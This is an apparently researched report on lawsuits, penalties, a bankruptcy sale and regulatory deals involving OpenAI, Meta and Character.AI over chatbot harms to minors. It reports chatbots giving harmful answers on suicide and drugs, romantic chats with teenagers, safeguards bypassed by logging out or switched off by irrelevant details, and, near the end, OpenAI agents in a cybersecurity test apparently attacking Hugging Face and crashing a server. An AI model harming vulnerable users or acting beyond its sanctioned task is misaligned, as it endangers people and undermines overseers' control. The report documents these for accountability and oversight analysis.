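| Each user under 13 | 20,000 | $200 million | Just under 2 days |
| Every user in Florida | 2 million | $20 billion | 6 months |

Despite its revenue, OpenAI had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion for the quarter, according to The Next Web, so it would have to pay a large penalty with investors' money.

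OpenAI can argue that few 12-year-olds read its LinkedIn page, so Florida shouldn't count every child as a victim of what the company posted there. Florida can reply that OpenAI made similar promises in many places and that each child was exposed to the product. A judge is very unlikely to impose $20 billion, because the figures are maximums and the Constitution forbids excessive fines.

Courts elsewhere have accepted very large counts of violations. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld a penalty of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson for misleading doctors and patients about pelvic mesh implants. The trial judge had counted brochures, web pages and other communications as violations, at $1,250 each. New York's law on AI companions avoids the need to count violations by setting a penalty of up to $15,000 a day, but this also keeps the total low.

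### How New Mexico's jury counted

New Mexico's case against Meta is the closest completed case for comparison, although it was mainly about social media. The state sued in December 2023, accusing Meta of misleading people about the risks to children on Facebook and Instagram. A jury heard the consumer protection claims in February and March 2026.

The jury could award at most $5,000 per violation. The state wanted about $2 billion, based on 208,000 monthly teenage users, according to Quartz. That works out at roughly two violations per teenager. But the judge, Bryan Biedscheid, told jurors to count only people under 18 who used the platform because Meta hadn't properly informed them of its risks, or who wouldn't have used it if they had known. New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026) records that the jury found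 75,000 violations and chose the maximum penalty for each, totaling $375 million.

Quartz reports that the jury found 37,500 violations of each of two provisions. One juror told the Santa Fe New Mexican that the jury based the number on its estimate of how many teenagers Meta might have affected. States normally don't have to show that anyone relied on a false claim, but the judge's instruction required the jury to consider a similar question when it set the penalty. If a Florida judge gives the same instruction, the state can't simply multiply $10,000 by the number of ChatGPT users.

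Biedscheid then held a second trial without a jury and ruled in August that Meta had created a public nuisance. He ordered it to pay another $567 million into a fund to reduce the harm, including $420 million for treatment. He allowed a five-year programme instead of the 15 years proposed by the state's expert, and reduced the amount because other social media companies shared responsibility. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, compares the fund to paying for an environmental cleanup, whereas the jury's penalty punishes past misconduct. The fund may pay for a New Mexico child's therapy, but families can't claim money from it for their own losses.

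### What the court ordered, and what it refused

Biedscheid also ordered Meta to limit under-18s to 90 hours a month across Facebook and Instagram and to prevent its chatbots from having romantic or sexualised interactions with them. Meta had complained that teenagers often get around its safety tools, yet it said it was surprised that they misused its chatbots. Biedscheid concluded that a company should expect such misuse. His reasoning doesn't bind other courts, but it could help families answer OpenAI's argument that Adam Raine misused ChatGPT.

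He refused some of the state's biggest requests. He ruled that changing Meta's recommendation algorithms would probably violate the First Amendment and Section 230. He agreed that autoplay and endless scrolling contribute to compulsive use, but he didn't want to restrict one company while its competitors carried on. He wrote that legislators and regulators were better placed to deal with features that the whole industry uses. This is a serious limit on injunctions, because a court can control only the companies in front of it, while a statute can cover the whole industry.

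The state also wanted an independent child safety monitor, but Biedscheid found the request too vague about what the monitor would measure and what would count as success. Instead, Meta must file a public report every six months, and the state can return to court if Meta breaks the order. That leaves the state to check much of Meta's work itself.

The orders cover only New Mexico, and Meta had no deadline to introduce the new safety measures, according to Education Week (2026). Meta said it would appeal. Biedscheid's order pauses the five-year compliance period during an appeal if Meta provides a bond, which guarantees payment if it loses. New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, told Source NM that this could take "months, if not years".

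### The private trial in Los Angeles

On 25 March 2026, the day after the New Mexico verdict, a Los Angeles jury decided a private lawsuit against Meta and YouTube. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman known as Kaley, said the platforms' addictive design had damaged her mental health from an early age.

| | New Mexico v. Meta | Kaley v. Meta and YouTube |
|---|---|---|
| Filed | 5 December 2023 | 2023 |
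| Jury verdict | 24 March 2026 | 25 March 2026 |
| Sum | $375 million penalty, plus $567 million for the fund | $3 million compensation, plus $3 million punitive damages |
| Who gets the money | The state and its programmes | Kaley, after her lawyers' fees |
| Orders to change the product | Five years of restrictions in New Mexico | None in the verdict |
| Challenges | Meta said it would appeal | Judge upheld the verdict in June; both companies appealed |

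The state's case wasn't noticeably faster, but it produced 157 times as much money. Kaley's own lawsuit, however, was much more useful to her than a state penalty would have been. The jury made Meta responsible for 70% of her award (Michigan Public, *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million*, 2026). One juror said they wanted the companies to "feel it" (Michigan Public, *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial*, 2026).

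The judgments may not have hurt Meta much. The company made a profit of about $60 billion in 2025, and investors seemed to shrug off the New Mexico judgments, according to the Associated Press' *New Mexico attorney general hopes Meta ruling leads to Big Tech review* (2026). At that rate, Meta earns the $942 million it owes New Mexico in less than six days, and its $4.2 million share of Kaley's award in about 37 minutes.

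The greater risk to Meta is how these cases affect other lawsuits. The Los Angeles verdict could influence thousands of similar cases (Huamani and Ortutay, *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable*, 2026). If 2,000 more plaintiffs each won $6 million, the total would be $12 billion. The trial judge upheld the award (MediaPost, *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, 2026), but Meta appealed, and YouTube joined the appeal in July (ABC News, *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction*, 2026). No appeals court appears to have ruled on either the New Mexico or the Los Angeles case by early December.

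Other cases have ended in settlements for undisclosed amounts. In May, for example, Meta, TikTok, Snap and YouTube settled with a Kentucky school district that had sought more than $60 million for a 15-year mental health programme, according to Fortune (2026). About 1,200 other districts were still suing.

### A certain settlement or a larger judgment

Meta agreed on 26 August to settle with 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories for up to $17.1 billion over ten years, and Texas made a separate deal worth more than $1 billion, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026). Only $12.1 billion of the larger deal is guaranteed. Meta will owe the other $5 billion if competing platforms adopt similar protections for young people, according to Washington Examiner's *Meta agrees to pay up to $17.1 billion* (2026). The guaranteed part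 averages $1.2 billion a year, or 2% of Meta's 2025 profit. Nobody outside the company knows whether that exceeds what it earned from the features that kept teenagers online.

A federal judge approved the agreement the same day, according to Mealey's *Judge Approves $17B Settlement In Meta Social Media Addiction MDL* (2026). The states got the independent oversight that New Mexico's judge had refused. An auditor will have broad access to Meta's information and can take concerns directly to the attorneys general, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026).

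Torrez thinks the states settled for too little, and says the deal doesn't go as far as what New Mexico won in court (Gioino, 2026, *Meta's $18 billion settlement leaves out the child protections*). New Mexico did win more per resident. Its judgments come to about $440 for each resident, while the multistate deal provides a maximum of about $60 for each resident of the places that joined. But New Mexico could lose its award on appeal, a risk the other states avoided by settling.

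The New Mexico Department of Justice is asking legislators to rewrite the state's consumer protection law to match the scale of harm technology companies can cause. Raising the $5,000 maximum per violation would increase future penalties. Defining a violation in the law would also help, because the $2 billion the state sought from Meta implied more than five times as many violations as the jury found.

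## The Character.AI bankruptcy

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026, nine months after it agreed to settle with Megan Garcia. It chose Chapter 11, which lets a company keep operating under a judge's supervision while it reorganises its debts or sells what it owns. Anyone who wants money from the company, including bereaved families and firms that rent it servers, now has to ask for it in Judge Brendan Shannon's court.

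### Why the company failed

Character.AI blamed its bankruptcy on high costs, "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement", according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026). Its chief executive, Colin Adams, told the court in a declaration that the company spent $56.1 million on computing in the first eight months of 2026, or about $7 million a month, and that its monthly revenue had never passed $5.3 million. It would therefore have lost money even without any lawsuits. *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026) reports that the company admits this, though it says that legal costs contributed.

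Lawsuits may also have hurt the company indirectly. They helped push it to limit what minors could do on the platform, which presumably cost it some revenue.

### From the filing to the auction

When Character.AI came to court, its only offer was from Disney, which would pay $20 million for a permanent, non-exclusive licence to some of its technology. Nobody had yet offered to buy the app, and Character.AI warned that it would shut down without a buyer, according to Tech Times UK's *Disney Wanted Its Characters Gone From Character.AI* (2026).

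On 14 October the attorneys general of 39 states and the District of Columbia sent the court a notice with nine conditions for any buyer of the app or its data. The conditions included effective age checks, no characters posing as therapists, doctors or lawyers, and no training of models on chats beyond what users had agreed to (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai faces 40 attorneys general over who can buy its users' chats*). The notice was not binding, but the states used it to warn bidders what to expect from them and to keep open the option of a formal objection. Three weeks later the company filed a standard contract for buyers that contained none of the nine conditions (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*).

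The U.S. Trustee, who supervises bankruptcies for the Justice Department, asked on 27 October for a consumer privacy ombudsman, an independent expert who advises the judge on selling personal data. *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the Trustee's office called the company's privacy policy "ambiguous". The office also pointed out that the chatbot told users who asked that it wouldn't share their conversations without permission.

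Character.AI replied that its privacy policy already allowed the transfer, according to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026). Bankruptcy law requires an ombudsman only if the company's policy forbids passing on personal data. On 30 October Shannon encouraged the company to consider an ombudsman but didn't insist on one. The U.S. Trustee appointed Lucy Thomson as ombudsman on 18 November. Oregon's attorney general announced that he had "secured" the appointment (Nguyen, 2026, *Keeping Kids Safe*), though the Trustee deserves at least as much credit.

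Thomson can recommend conditions, but she can't block the sale. Even if a company's policy forbids a transfer, a judge can approve it after hearing from an ombudsman, unless someone shows that the sale would break another law. The states could argue that selling the chats would be deceptive because the product itself had promised to keep them secret.

On 14 November, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, which was one day old, offered $10 million in cash for the app and agreed to take on some liabilities. Character.AI tried to keep the bidder's backer secret, but Shannon approved the LLC as the opening bidder only on condition that the backer be named. Harrison Dupré reports that it was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm.

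The states objected on 20 November, by which time their coalition had grown to 42 attorneys general (California Department of Justice, 2026, *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns*). They opposed selling the chat histories of the company's 21 million or more US accounts, including those registered to minors. They complained that the buyer would have no duty to delete a user's data on request (Duncan, 2026, *AG Rayfield Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character AI Users’ Private Chats*). Many of these accounts must be dormant, since the Trustee's office counted only 12 million monthly users worldwide. Someone who tried the app as a teenager in 2023 may not hear about the sale in time to request deletion.

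### The result of the auction

Smirks and Pangs won the app on 1 December with a bid of more than $32 million, including $24.7 million in cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney won its licence for the original $20 million. Investors had valued the whole company at $1 billion in 2023.

The states made one large gain. Under the final terms, Smirks and Pangs will not receive the accounts or associated data of users under 18, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*. But Character.AI can exclude only the users it knows are under 18, and the states fear that it has classified many children as adults.

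Leaving out the accounts may not remove the children's data from the models. Character.AI trains its models on users' conversations, and *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* (Jones, 2026) points out that a model can retain personal information after its owner deletes the original chats. Jones wants Shannon to pause the sale until someone has checked how the company built the models. The states asked Shannon to exclude models trained on sensitive data, citing cases in which the FTC made companies destroy such models. In 2022, for example, the FTC required the diet company WW to destroy any algorithms it had built with data collected from children under 13 through its Kurbo programme.

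The FTC orders are a useful precedent, but the FTC had accused those companies of breaking the law, whereas Shannon is only deciding whether to approve a sale. Destroying the models would also remove part of what the creditors hope to sell. But Adams says that the company had moved from developing its own models to adapting open-weight ones, which anyone can download. A buyer could probably repeat the adaptation without the children's chats for much less than building a model from scratch would cost.

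Shannon had not approved either sale by early December. He was due to hear the objections on 7 and 8 December, and the company hoped to complete both sales by the end of the month.

### The pause on lawsuits

When a company files for bankruptcy, an automatic stay stops most lawsuits against it and most attempts to collect its debts. Without the stay, the first family to win a judgment might take all the money. A family can ask the bankruptcy judge to lift the stay, and judges often agree if the family promises to collect only from an insurer. If the family and the company can't agree on what an injury claim is worth, an ordinary federal court decides, and the family can ask for a jury.

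Section 362(b)(4) of the Bankruptcy Code makes an exception for governments. A state can start or continue a case under its "police and regulatory power", which covers public safety and consumer protection, and it can enforce any resulting order except an order to pay money. Kentucky can therefore keep suing Character.AI. It can get an injunction against characters posing as therapists and ask the judge in its case to set a penalty. But to collect the penalty, it must file a claim in Delaware and wait with the other creditors. Families don't get this exception, even if they sue under the same consumer protection law.

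Obeying an injunction also costs money, so the distinction isn't always clear. In *Penn Terra v. Department of Environmental Resources* (1984), the federal appeals court that covers Delaware let Pennsylvania make a bankrupt coal company repair land it had mined, even though the repairs would use up money its creditors wanted. By the same reasoning, a state could probably make Character.AI pay for better age checks while it still runs the app. Such an order would have little effect after the sale, which is partly why the states have put so much effort into the sale's terms.

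### Who gets paid first

| Order | Who is paid | Examples here |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lenders with collateral | Any lender with a claim on particular assets, up to their value |
| 2 | Costs of the bankruptcy | Lawyers, bankers, and servers used since 12 October |
| 3 | Priority debts | Some unpaid wages and taxes |
| 4 | Ordinary creditors | Suppliers, injured users, families with unpaid settlements |
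| 5 | Penalties and punitive damages | State civil penalties |
| 6 | Shareholders | Investors |

Penalties rank this low in Chapter 7, the procedure for closing a company down. Chapter 11 doesn't fix their rank in the same way, but any creditor can insist on getting at least what it would have got under Chapter 7, so the result is usually similar. New Mexico's penalty against Meta was many times larger than any one family's award, but when a company is bankrupt, a family is likely to be paid before the state.

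Both may get little. Character.AI filed with more than $50 million in debt, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. The two sales would bring in $44.7 million in cash. But the company was losing $8 million to $9 million a month in August, and at that rate it would lose more than $20 million between the filing and the end of December.

Suppose that $20 million is left for ordinary creditors, who together claim $80 million (these numbers are invented). Each gets 25 cents on the dollar. A family owed a $4 million settlement receives $1 million, and a state owed a $10 million penalty receives nothing.

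It isn't publicly known whether the families who settled in January have all received their money. Garcia's case was formally dismissed only in October, according to Jones. If Character.AI itself paid a family in the 90 days before filing for bankruptcy, the other creditors could try to recover the payment. They would be much less likely to succeed if Google or an insurer had paid.

Much of Disney's spending won't go to the creditors. It has agreed to hire more than 60 of Character.AI's staff and pay them about $180 million over three years, nine times the price of the licence, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by Yang (2026), writing in Chinese for DoNews. The staff were probably the most valuable thing the company had, but creditors can't sell employees to recover what they are owed. Disney can fairly say that it is paying for future work, and that it could have hired these people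 without giving the creditors anything.

### Could anyone else pay?

The stay normally protects only the bankrupt company, so a new plaintiff could still sue Google as a component supplier, the theory Judge Conway accepted in Garcia's case. But under Florida law, each defendant generally pays only for its own share of the fault. If a jury awarded $10 million and found Google 20% at fault, the plaintiff would get $2 million from Google and have to seek the other $8 million from Character.AI, which can't pay it. Kentucky can also pursue Character.AI's founders, whom it named in its complaint.

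Much of the $2.7 billion from Google's 2024 deal reportedly went to shareholders, and creditors might question those payments. The estate of a bankrupt company can recover payments that the company made while insolvent if it got too little in return. Federal law covers only payments made within two years before the bankruptcy, and Google made the deal 26 months before. State laws often cover four years, but federal law protects many share buyouts from such claims. Nobody appears to have brought one.

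Liability insurance might be a better source of money for families, because an insurer's payment for an injury usually doesn't reduce what the other creditors share. It is unclear what insurance Character.AI had. An insurer could dispute whether a chatbot's words are the kind of accident its policy covers, and insurance rarely pays civil penalties.

The families probably can't sue the buyer over past harm. Character.AI is selling its assets "free and clear" of claims, according to *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice*. People who never had a fair chance to take part in the bankruptcy may be an exception. In 2016 a federal appeals court in New York let drivers sue the new General Motors over faulty ignition switches, because the old company had known about the defect and hadn't told them about the sale of its business. A family that finds a child's chats next year might make a similar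 argument, although a judge in Delaware wouldn't have to accept it.

### The case for the sale

Character.AI denies that it is selling data to a data buyer. Smirks and Pangs intends to keep running the app, and adult users would keep their accounts, characters and chat histories. If the app closed instead, people who had become attached to a character would suddenly lose it. The company can also argue that long investigations of its data would use up money it owes to creditors.

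Creditors, including injured families, generally want the highest price. Any condition that makes the app less valuable leaves them less money, so the states are partly asking Shannon to protect current users at the expense of earlier victims. The auction suggests this conflict is smaller than it looks. The cash offered for the app rose from $10 million to $24.7 million, even though the final deal leaves out the minors' accounts. Other conditions, such as destroying the models, could cost the creditors much more.

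### Could a buyer drop the limits on minors?

The states warned the court that a buyer could reverse the limits Character.AI had placed on minors. They appear to be right about the law, because the company adopted the limits voluntarily and a buyer doesn't automatically take over the seller's promises. Character.AI says that Smirks and Pangs is committed to maintaining its safety standards, but the states would find it hard to enforce such a general statement. Leaving the old accounts behind also doesn't stop a 15-year-old from opening a new one.

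A buyer must keep some protections, because California's and New York's laws on companion chatbots apply to whoever operates the app. But neither law requires the operator to keep minors off it.

Fear of lawsuits might persuade Smirks and Pangs to keep the limits, since it couldn't blame the previous owner for a new death. But the company was set up in November to make this purchase, and it could go bankrupt too if it lost a large case. Its investors would normally lose only what they had put in.

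Shannon could remove most of the doubt by writing the limits into his order approving the sale. If the buyer dropped them, he could hold the buyer in contempt. He might hesitate to design safety rules for an app in a case about debts, so the states may do better to negotiate terms with the buyer and ask him to include them in the order. In 2025, the buyer of the genetic testing company 23andMe similarly agreed to honour its privacy policy and let customers delete their data. A bankruptcy judge approved that sale, although several states still objected.

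An injunction won before October might not have automatically bound the buyer, but with one, the states could have asked Shannon to preserve an existing legal duty rather than create a new one.

### The company's records

Bankruptcy has already revealed information that the lawsuits didn't. Adams had to explain the company's finances to the court, which made its spending on computing public. The FTC asked for similar financial information in its 2025 study but promised to keep it confidential. Creditors can also ask a judge for permission to question a bankrupt company's officials and get its documents. This power is so broad that judges compare it to a fishing expedition. A family with a claim could use it to ask for the company's safety tests, though the judge might refuse if the family only wanted evidence for a lawsuit elsewhere.

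Someone must look after these records once the company has sold its business and most of its staff have moved to Disney. The minors' accounts are the hardest case. Deleting them would protect children from a later sale or leak, but it could also destroy the only evidence of what a character told a child, and some parents don't yet know that their child used the app. The company could seal the accounts for several years and release a child's chats only to the family or under a court order. It did not say in its announcement of the auction results whether it will keep or delete the accounts.

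## What companies changed under pressure

Character.AI stopped under-18s from chatting freely with its characters in November 2025, without a court order and almost a year before it went bankrupt. OpenAI and Meta also added protections for teenagers soon after lawsuits, official inquiries and damaging news reports. The Center for Humane Technology, which advised the Raines' lawyers, argues that lawsuits like theirs can change the whole industry. The timing of the changes is consistent with that argument, but also with several other explanations.

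| Date and change | What came shortly before | Company's stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| 26 August 2025: OpenAI admits weaknesses in ChatGPT's safeguards and promises parental controls | Letter from 44 attorneys general (25 August), Raine lawsuit (26 August) | Recent cases of people using ChatGPT in acute crises |
| 29 August 2025: Meta tells its chatbots to avoid self-harm and romance with teenagers, and limits which characters they can use | Reuters report on Meta's guidelines (14 August), the same letter | It was still learning how young people use chatbots |
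| 29 September 2025: OpenAI launches parental controls | Raine lawsuit, FTC orders, Senate hearing | Families need help setting rules for teenagers |
| 25 November 2025: Character.AI ends open-ended chat for under-18s | More lawsuits, FTC orders, California's SB 243 | News reports and questions from regulators |
| 20 January 2026: OpenAI starts rolling out age prediction | Seven more lawsuits (6 November) | Teenagers need stronger protection than adults |
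| 23 January 2026: Meta says it will suspend teenagers' access to AI characters | New Mexico's trial, due in February | It was building a version with parental controls |
| 26 February 2026: OpenAI tells Canada it has loosened its test for reporting threats to police | Tumbler Ridge shooting, press report, summons from a minister | Dangerous users may not reveal a full plan |

None of these changes was binding when the company announced it. The law now requires small parts of the list. SB 243 sets some minimum protections in California, and New Mexico's court order bars Meta's chatbots from romantic conversations with minors in that state.

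### OpenAI after the Raine lawsuit

OpenAI published *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) on the day the Raines sued. The company wrote that it had planned to wait until after its next major update, but that "recent heartbreaking cases" had made it important to share more now. The post did not mention the lawsuit. By OpenAI's account, publicity about these cases affected the timing of the announcement, while work on the safeguards was already under way.

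A week later, OpenAI said that within a month parents would be able to link their account to a teenager's, switch off features such as memory, and get an alert if the software detected acute distress (*Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone*, 2025). The company said it had begun building these controls earlier that year, and it released them on schedule.

By then OpenAI was under pressure from officials and the public. California's and Delaware's attorneys general had written to its board on 5 September, the FTC had sent its orders on 11 September, and Matthew Raine had testified to the Senate on 16 September. Sam Altman announced the age prediction system just before that hearing.

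OpenAI also needed two of these officials, California's Rob Bonta and Delaware's Kathy Jennings, to accept its plan to become a more conventional business. Insurance Journal's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI’s Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025) reports that Altman and other senior executives met Bonta that September. Bonta said he found Altman "authentically committed" to dealing with the problems, but he also noted that the restructuring gave OpenAI a reason other than its users' safety to make changes.

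Other ideas took longer to introduce. In August 2025, OpenAI suggested it might let users choose someone for ChatGPT to contact in a severe crisis. It began offering this to adults on 7 May 2026, according to the company's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026). OpenAI evidently kept working on the idea after the first wave of publicity, though plaintiffs continued to file new lawsuits during that time.

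### Character.AI and Meta

Character.AI first responded to Megan Garcia's lawsuit in October 2024 by announcing a pop-up that directed suicidal users to a crisis line. That December, days after two Texas families sued, it announced a separate, more cautious model for teenagers. It did not announce a ban on open-ended chat for teenagers until October 2025. If Garcia's lawsuit led to the ban, the lawsuits and inquiries that followed probably contributed.

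On 28 October 2025, two senators introduced a bill to ban companion chatbots for minors, and Character.AI announced its own ban the next day. The company can hardly have planned such a large change overnight, so the bill's introduction probably didn't cause it, but the company may have known that the bill was coming.

Meta first acted in August 2025, when it set limits 15 days after the Reuters report on its guidelines. In October it promised to let parents switch the characters off. In January 2026, about ten days before New Mexico's trial was due to start, it said that teenagers would lose access until a new version was ready. Meta's lawyers would not have wanted jurors to hear that teenagers were still chatting with the characters, but the company was already rebuilding the feature, so the timing could be a coincidence.

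### Telling the police about threats

In its August 2025 post, OpenAI said a small team reviewed the conversations of users who seemed to be planning to hurt others. The team could ban an account, and the company might tell the police if it found an imminent threat of serious physical harm. OpenAI didn't refer cases of self-harm to the police, citing users' privacy. Altman changed part of this in September, when he said the company would try to reach the parents of a suicidal teenager and, if it couldn't and the danger was imminent, would contact the authorities.

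When OpenAI banned the Tumbler Ridge shooter's account in June 2025, it decided that the case didn't meet its criteria for referral to the police. Ten days after the shooting on 10 February 2026, The Wall Street Journal revealed that employees had debated calling the police. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, summoned the company's executives. On 26 February OpenAI told him that it had made its criteria more flexible, because a user could be dangerous without discussing the target, method and timing of an attack. It said it would have reported the account under the new criteria.

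The victims had not yet sued, so the press and the minister probably did more than the courts to bring about this disclosure, though OpenAI must have expected lawsuits.

Reporting more people to the police could also do harm. ChatGPT has more than 900 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work*. As an invented example, suppose one in a million is planning violence, and software flags 99% of them and 0.1% of everyone else. It would flag 891 dangerous people and about 900,000 harmless ones. Human reviewers would have to tell them apart, and a looser standard for reporting would send police to the homes of more people who were writing fiction or venting. To judge the new policy, outsiders would need to know how many people OpenAI reports and how many of them turn out to be dangerous.

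### Do the safeguards work?

OpenAI said in its August post that GPT-5 gave over 25% fewer bad responses in mental health emergencies than GPT-4o, the model Adam Raine had used. But that autumn, the Center for Countering Digital Hate tested both models with the same 120 prompts about suicide, eating disorders and drugs. GPT-5 gave harmful answers to 63 and GPT-4o to 52.

The test used too few prompts for that gap to show that GPT-5 was worse. If the models were equally bad, a gap this large would occur by chance about one time in seven. But the result is hard to reconcile with a big improvement on this kind of request. OpenAI objected that the researchers had used its tool for software developers, which lacks some of ChatGPT's safeguards, and that they had missed an update in early October.

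Other tests covered the finished product:

- **Parental controls.** A Washington Post columnist got around them in about five minutes in October 2025 by logging out and creating a new account. An alert about self-harm took about a day to reach him as the parent. This was one person's experiment, but any teenager could repeat it.
- **Long conversations.** Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, and a Stanford psychiatry lab tested ChatGPT, Meta AI and two other chatbots with teenagers' accounts. They reported in November 2025 that the chatbots handled explicit mentions of suicide fairly well but missed warning signs spread over a longer conversation. That is the weakness OpenAI had admitted in August.
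- **The crisis banner.** Researchers at Mount Sinai in New York tested ChatGPT Health, a version for medical questions, with an invented patient who was thinking of taking a lot of pills. A banner offering help appeared in all 16 attempts. When they added normal laboratory results to the same words, it appeared in none. The case was only one of many in their study, but it shows how an irrelevant detail can switch a safeguard off.

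Age prediction is harder for outsiders to test, because they don't know users' real ages. The Wall Street Journal reported in March 2026 that the system had at one point mistaken about 12% of minors for adults, an error that would give them the adult version. Character.AI's ban has the same weakness, because it works only on users the company recognises as children.

These tests suggest that the safeguards help in obvious cases and fail in some of the harder ones. The tests can't show whether fewer people have died, because researchers would also need to know how often users came to harm before and after each change, and what other help those users had.

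### Why a charity had to listen

California and Delaware got OpenAI to change more in October 2025 than any family had. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit with a mission to ensure that very capable AI benefits all of humanity. An ordinary person usually can't sue to make a charity keep to its purpose, so the law gives that job to the attorney general. In Delaware, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, which for OpenAI means "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). California supervises charities that operate or hold assets in the state, even those incorporated elsewhere.

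OpenAI wanted to turn its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that also pursues a public purpose. If either attorney general had objected, the company could have faced a long court fight. Even a delay would have been expensive, because SoftBank could cut its planned investment by billions of dollars if OpenAI didn't restructure by the end of 2025. Bonta and Jennings could therefore demand changes without proving that ChatGPT had hurt anyone. A bereaved family can sue OpenAI for damages but has no say in how the company is structured.

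The deaths gave the two officials a reason to use this leverage. They told OpenAI's board in their September letter that the restructuring was "subject to review", according to Kelley Drye's *Too Much Chatter?*. WHYY's *Attorneys general warn OpenAI and other tech companies to improve chatbot safety* reports that they called the recent deaths "unacceptable", said OpenAI's charitable mission requires it to deploy AI safely, and promised to enforce that duty.

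Elon Musk tried to enforce the same mission through a private lawsuit. His lawyer said the attorneys general couldn't "sanitize" OpenAI's conduct with a "hastily arranged deal", according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Lawyer Vows Legal Fight to Unwind OpenAI Restructuring* (2025). A jury rejected Musk's case in 2026.

### What OpenAI agreed to

Seven weeks after the letter, OpenAI signed the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). Delaware obtained similar commitments. The main safety terms are:

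- On questions of safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, and not shareholders' profits.
- The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can require changes to a model or halt its release, even if it falls within OpenAI's own risk limits.
- The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, may not be a director of the company, but he can attend its board meetings and see what its directors see.
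- Senior company officials must be available to meet Bonta's office every quarter, and the nonprofit must give him 21 days' notice before it consents to a change in the company's control or mission.
- OpenAI "will continue to undertake measures to mitigate risks to teens and others".

Only the last promise mentions teenagers, and it is the weakest. It sets no standard, and the word "continue" implies that OpenAI was already doing what the state wanted. The agreement doesn't require parental controls, age checks or tests of long conversations. The other terms concern who makes decisions, so they protect users only if those people decide well.

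Much of the agreement also preserves existing powers. The committee could already halt releases before the restructuring, and California's text says it will keep that authority. The states' main achievement was stopping OpenAI from removing such controls. OpenAI's original plan would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business, and Delaware says OpenAI changed course after "engagement and prompting" by Jennings and Bonta.

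In its *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), Not For Private Gain, a coalition that opposed the restructuring, said the result was contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission but a "substantial improvement" on the first proposal. EyesOnOpenAI, a group of over 60 California nonprofits, had gone further and asked the state to make OpenAI transfer its assets to an independent charity, according to CalMatters' *OpenAI Cuts Sweetheart Deal with CA Attorney General*.

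### Can the states enforce it?

If OpenAI breaks the agreement, Bonta can take it to the Superior Court in San Francisco. OpenAI can't end the agreement without his office's written consent. But the agreement sets no penalty for a breach, so he would probably have to ask a judge to order OpenAI to comply. Bonta agreed not to object to the restructuring on the condition that OpenAI had given him accurate information, which would help him if it had misled him. Undoing the restructuring would still be very difficult once the public had bought shares.

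Only the state and OpenAI are parties to the agreement, so the Raines couldn't sue over a breach. Outsiders can only petition Bonta. According to the Economic Security Project, EyesOnOpenAI has asked him to review whether the nonprofit is keeping its commitments and is independent enough to oversee the company.

There is little evidence of how the committee uses its powers. When the deal was announced, a critic named Weissman told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because it had never imposed its values on the business. But Kolter later testified at Musk's trial that the committee had twice formally asked OpenAI to delay models and had met no resistance, according to Not For Private Gain (2026). He didn't say why the committee asked for the delays, so it is hard to tell how serious the problems were.

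The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 was a harder test of the committee's oversight. On 27 June, according to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI's staff connected suspicious activity to a cybersecurity test but advised that stopping the test "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests three days later. It isn't publicly known whether anyone told the committee. The coalition also found no public sign that the committee, whose members are part-time directors, has staff of its own.

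Most of the directors also have divided loyalties. Nine of the nonprofit's 11 directors sit on the company's board too, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, an advocacy group's review of the agreement's first year. The other two are Kolter and Paul Christiano. OpenAI appointed Christiano on 9 September 2026, about six weeks before its deadline for adding a second director who serves only the nonprofit.

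Bonta sued in November under California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. These let him seek penalties and a cleanup order, neither of which the agreement provides. He also wants OpenAI to give up profits from practices he considers dangerous, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). OpenAI replied that every major AI laboratory has the same problem with its models, and that it had strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports since the attack. A year of regular access to OpenAI's executives had evidently not given Bonta enough confidence or information to avoid a lawsuit.

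### What caused the changes?

A change that follows a lawsuit may have other causes. OpenAI says it started work on parental controls before the Raines sued. Even if that is true, the lawsuit could have led the company to launch them sooner or add the alerts for parents. The attorneys general, the FTC, senators and reporters all pressed OpenAI within the same few weeks, often in response to the same deaths. The Raines' lawsuit may also have helped prompt some of the officials' letters.

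OpenAI's internal schedules would be the best evidence of whether pressure sped up the launch of parental controls. If its July 2025 plans set the launch for December, and on 27 August the company moved it to September, that would show that pressure brought the launch forward by about three months. Emails about the Raines' lawsuit or Bonta's review could show which pressure mattered more. The FTC or the families' lawyers may be able to get such records.

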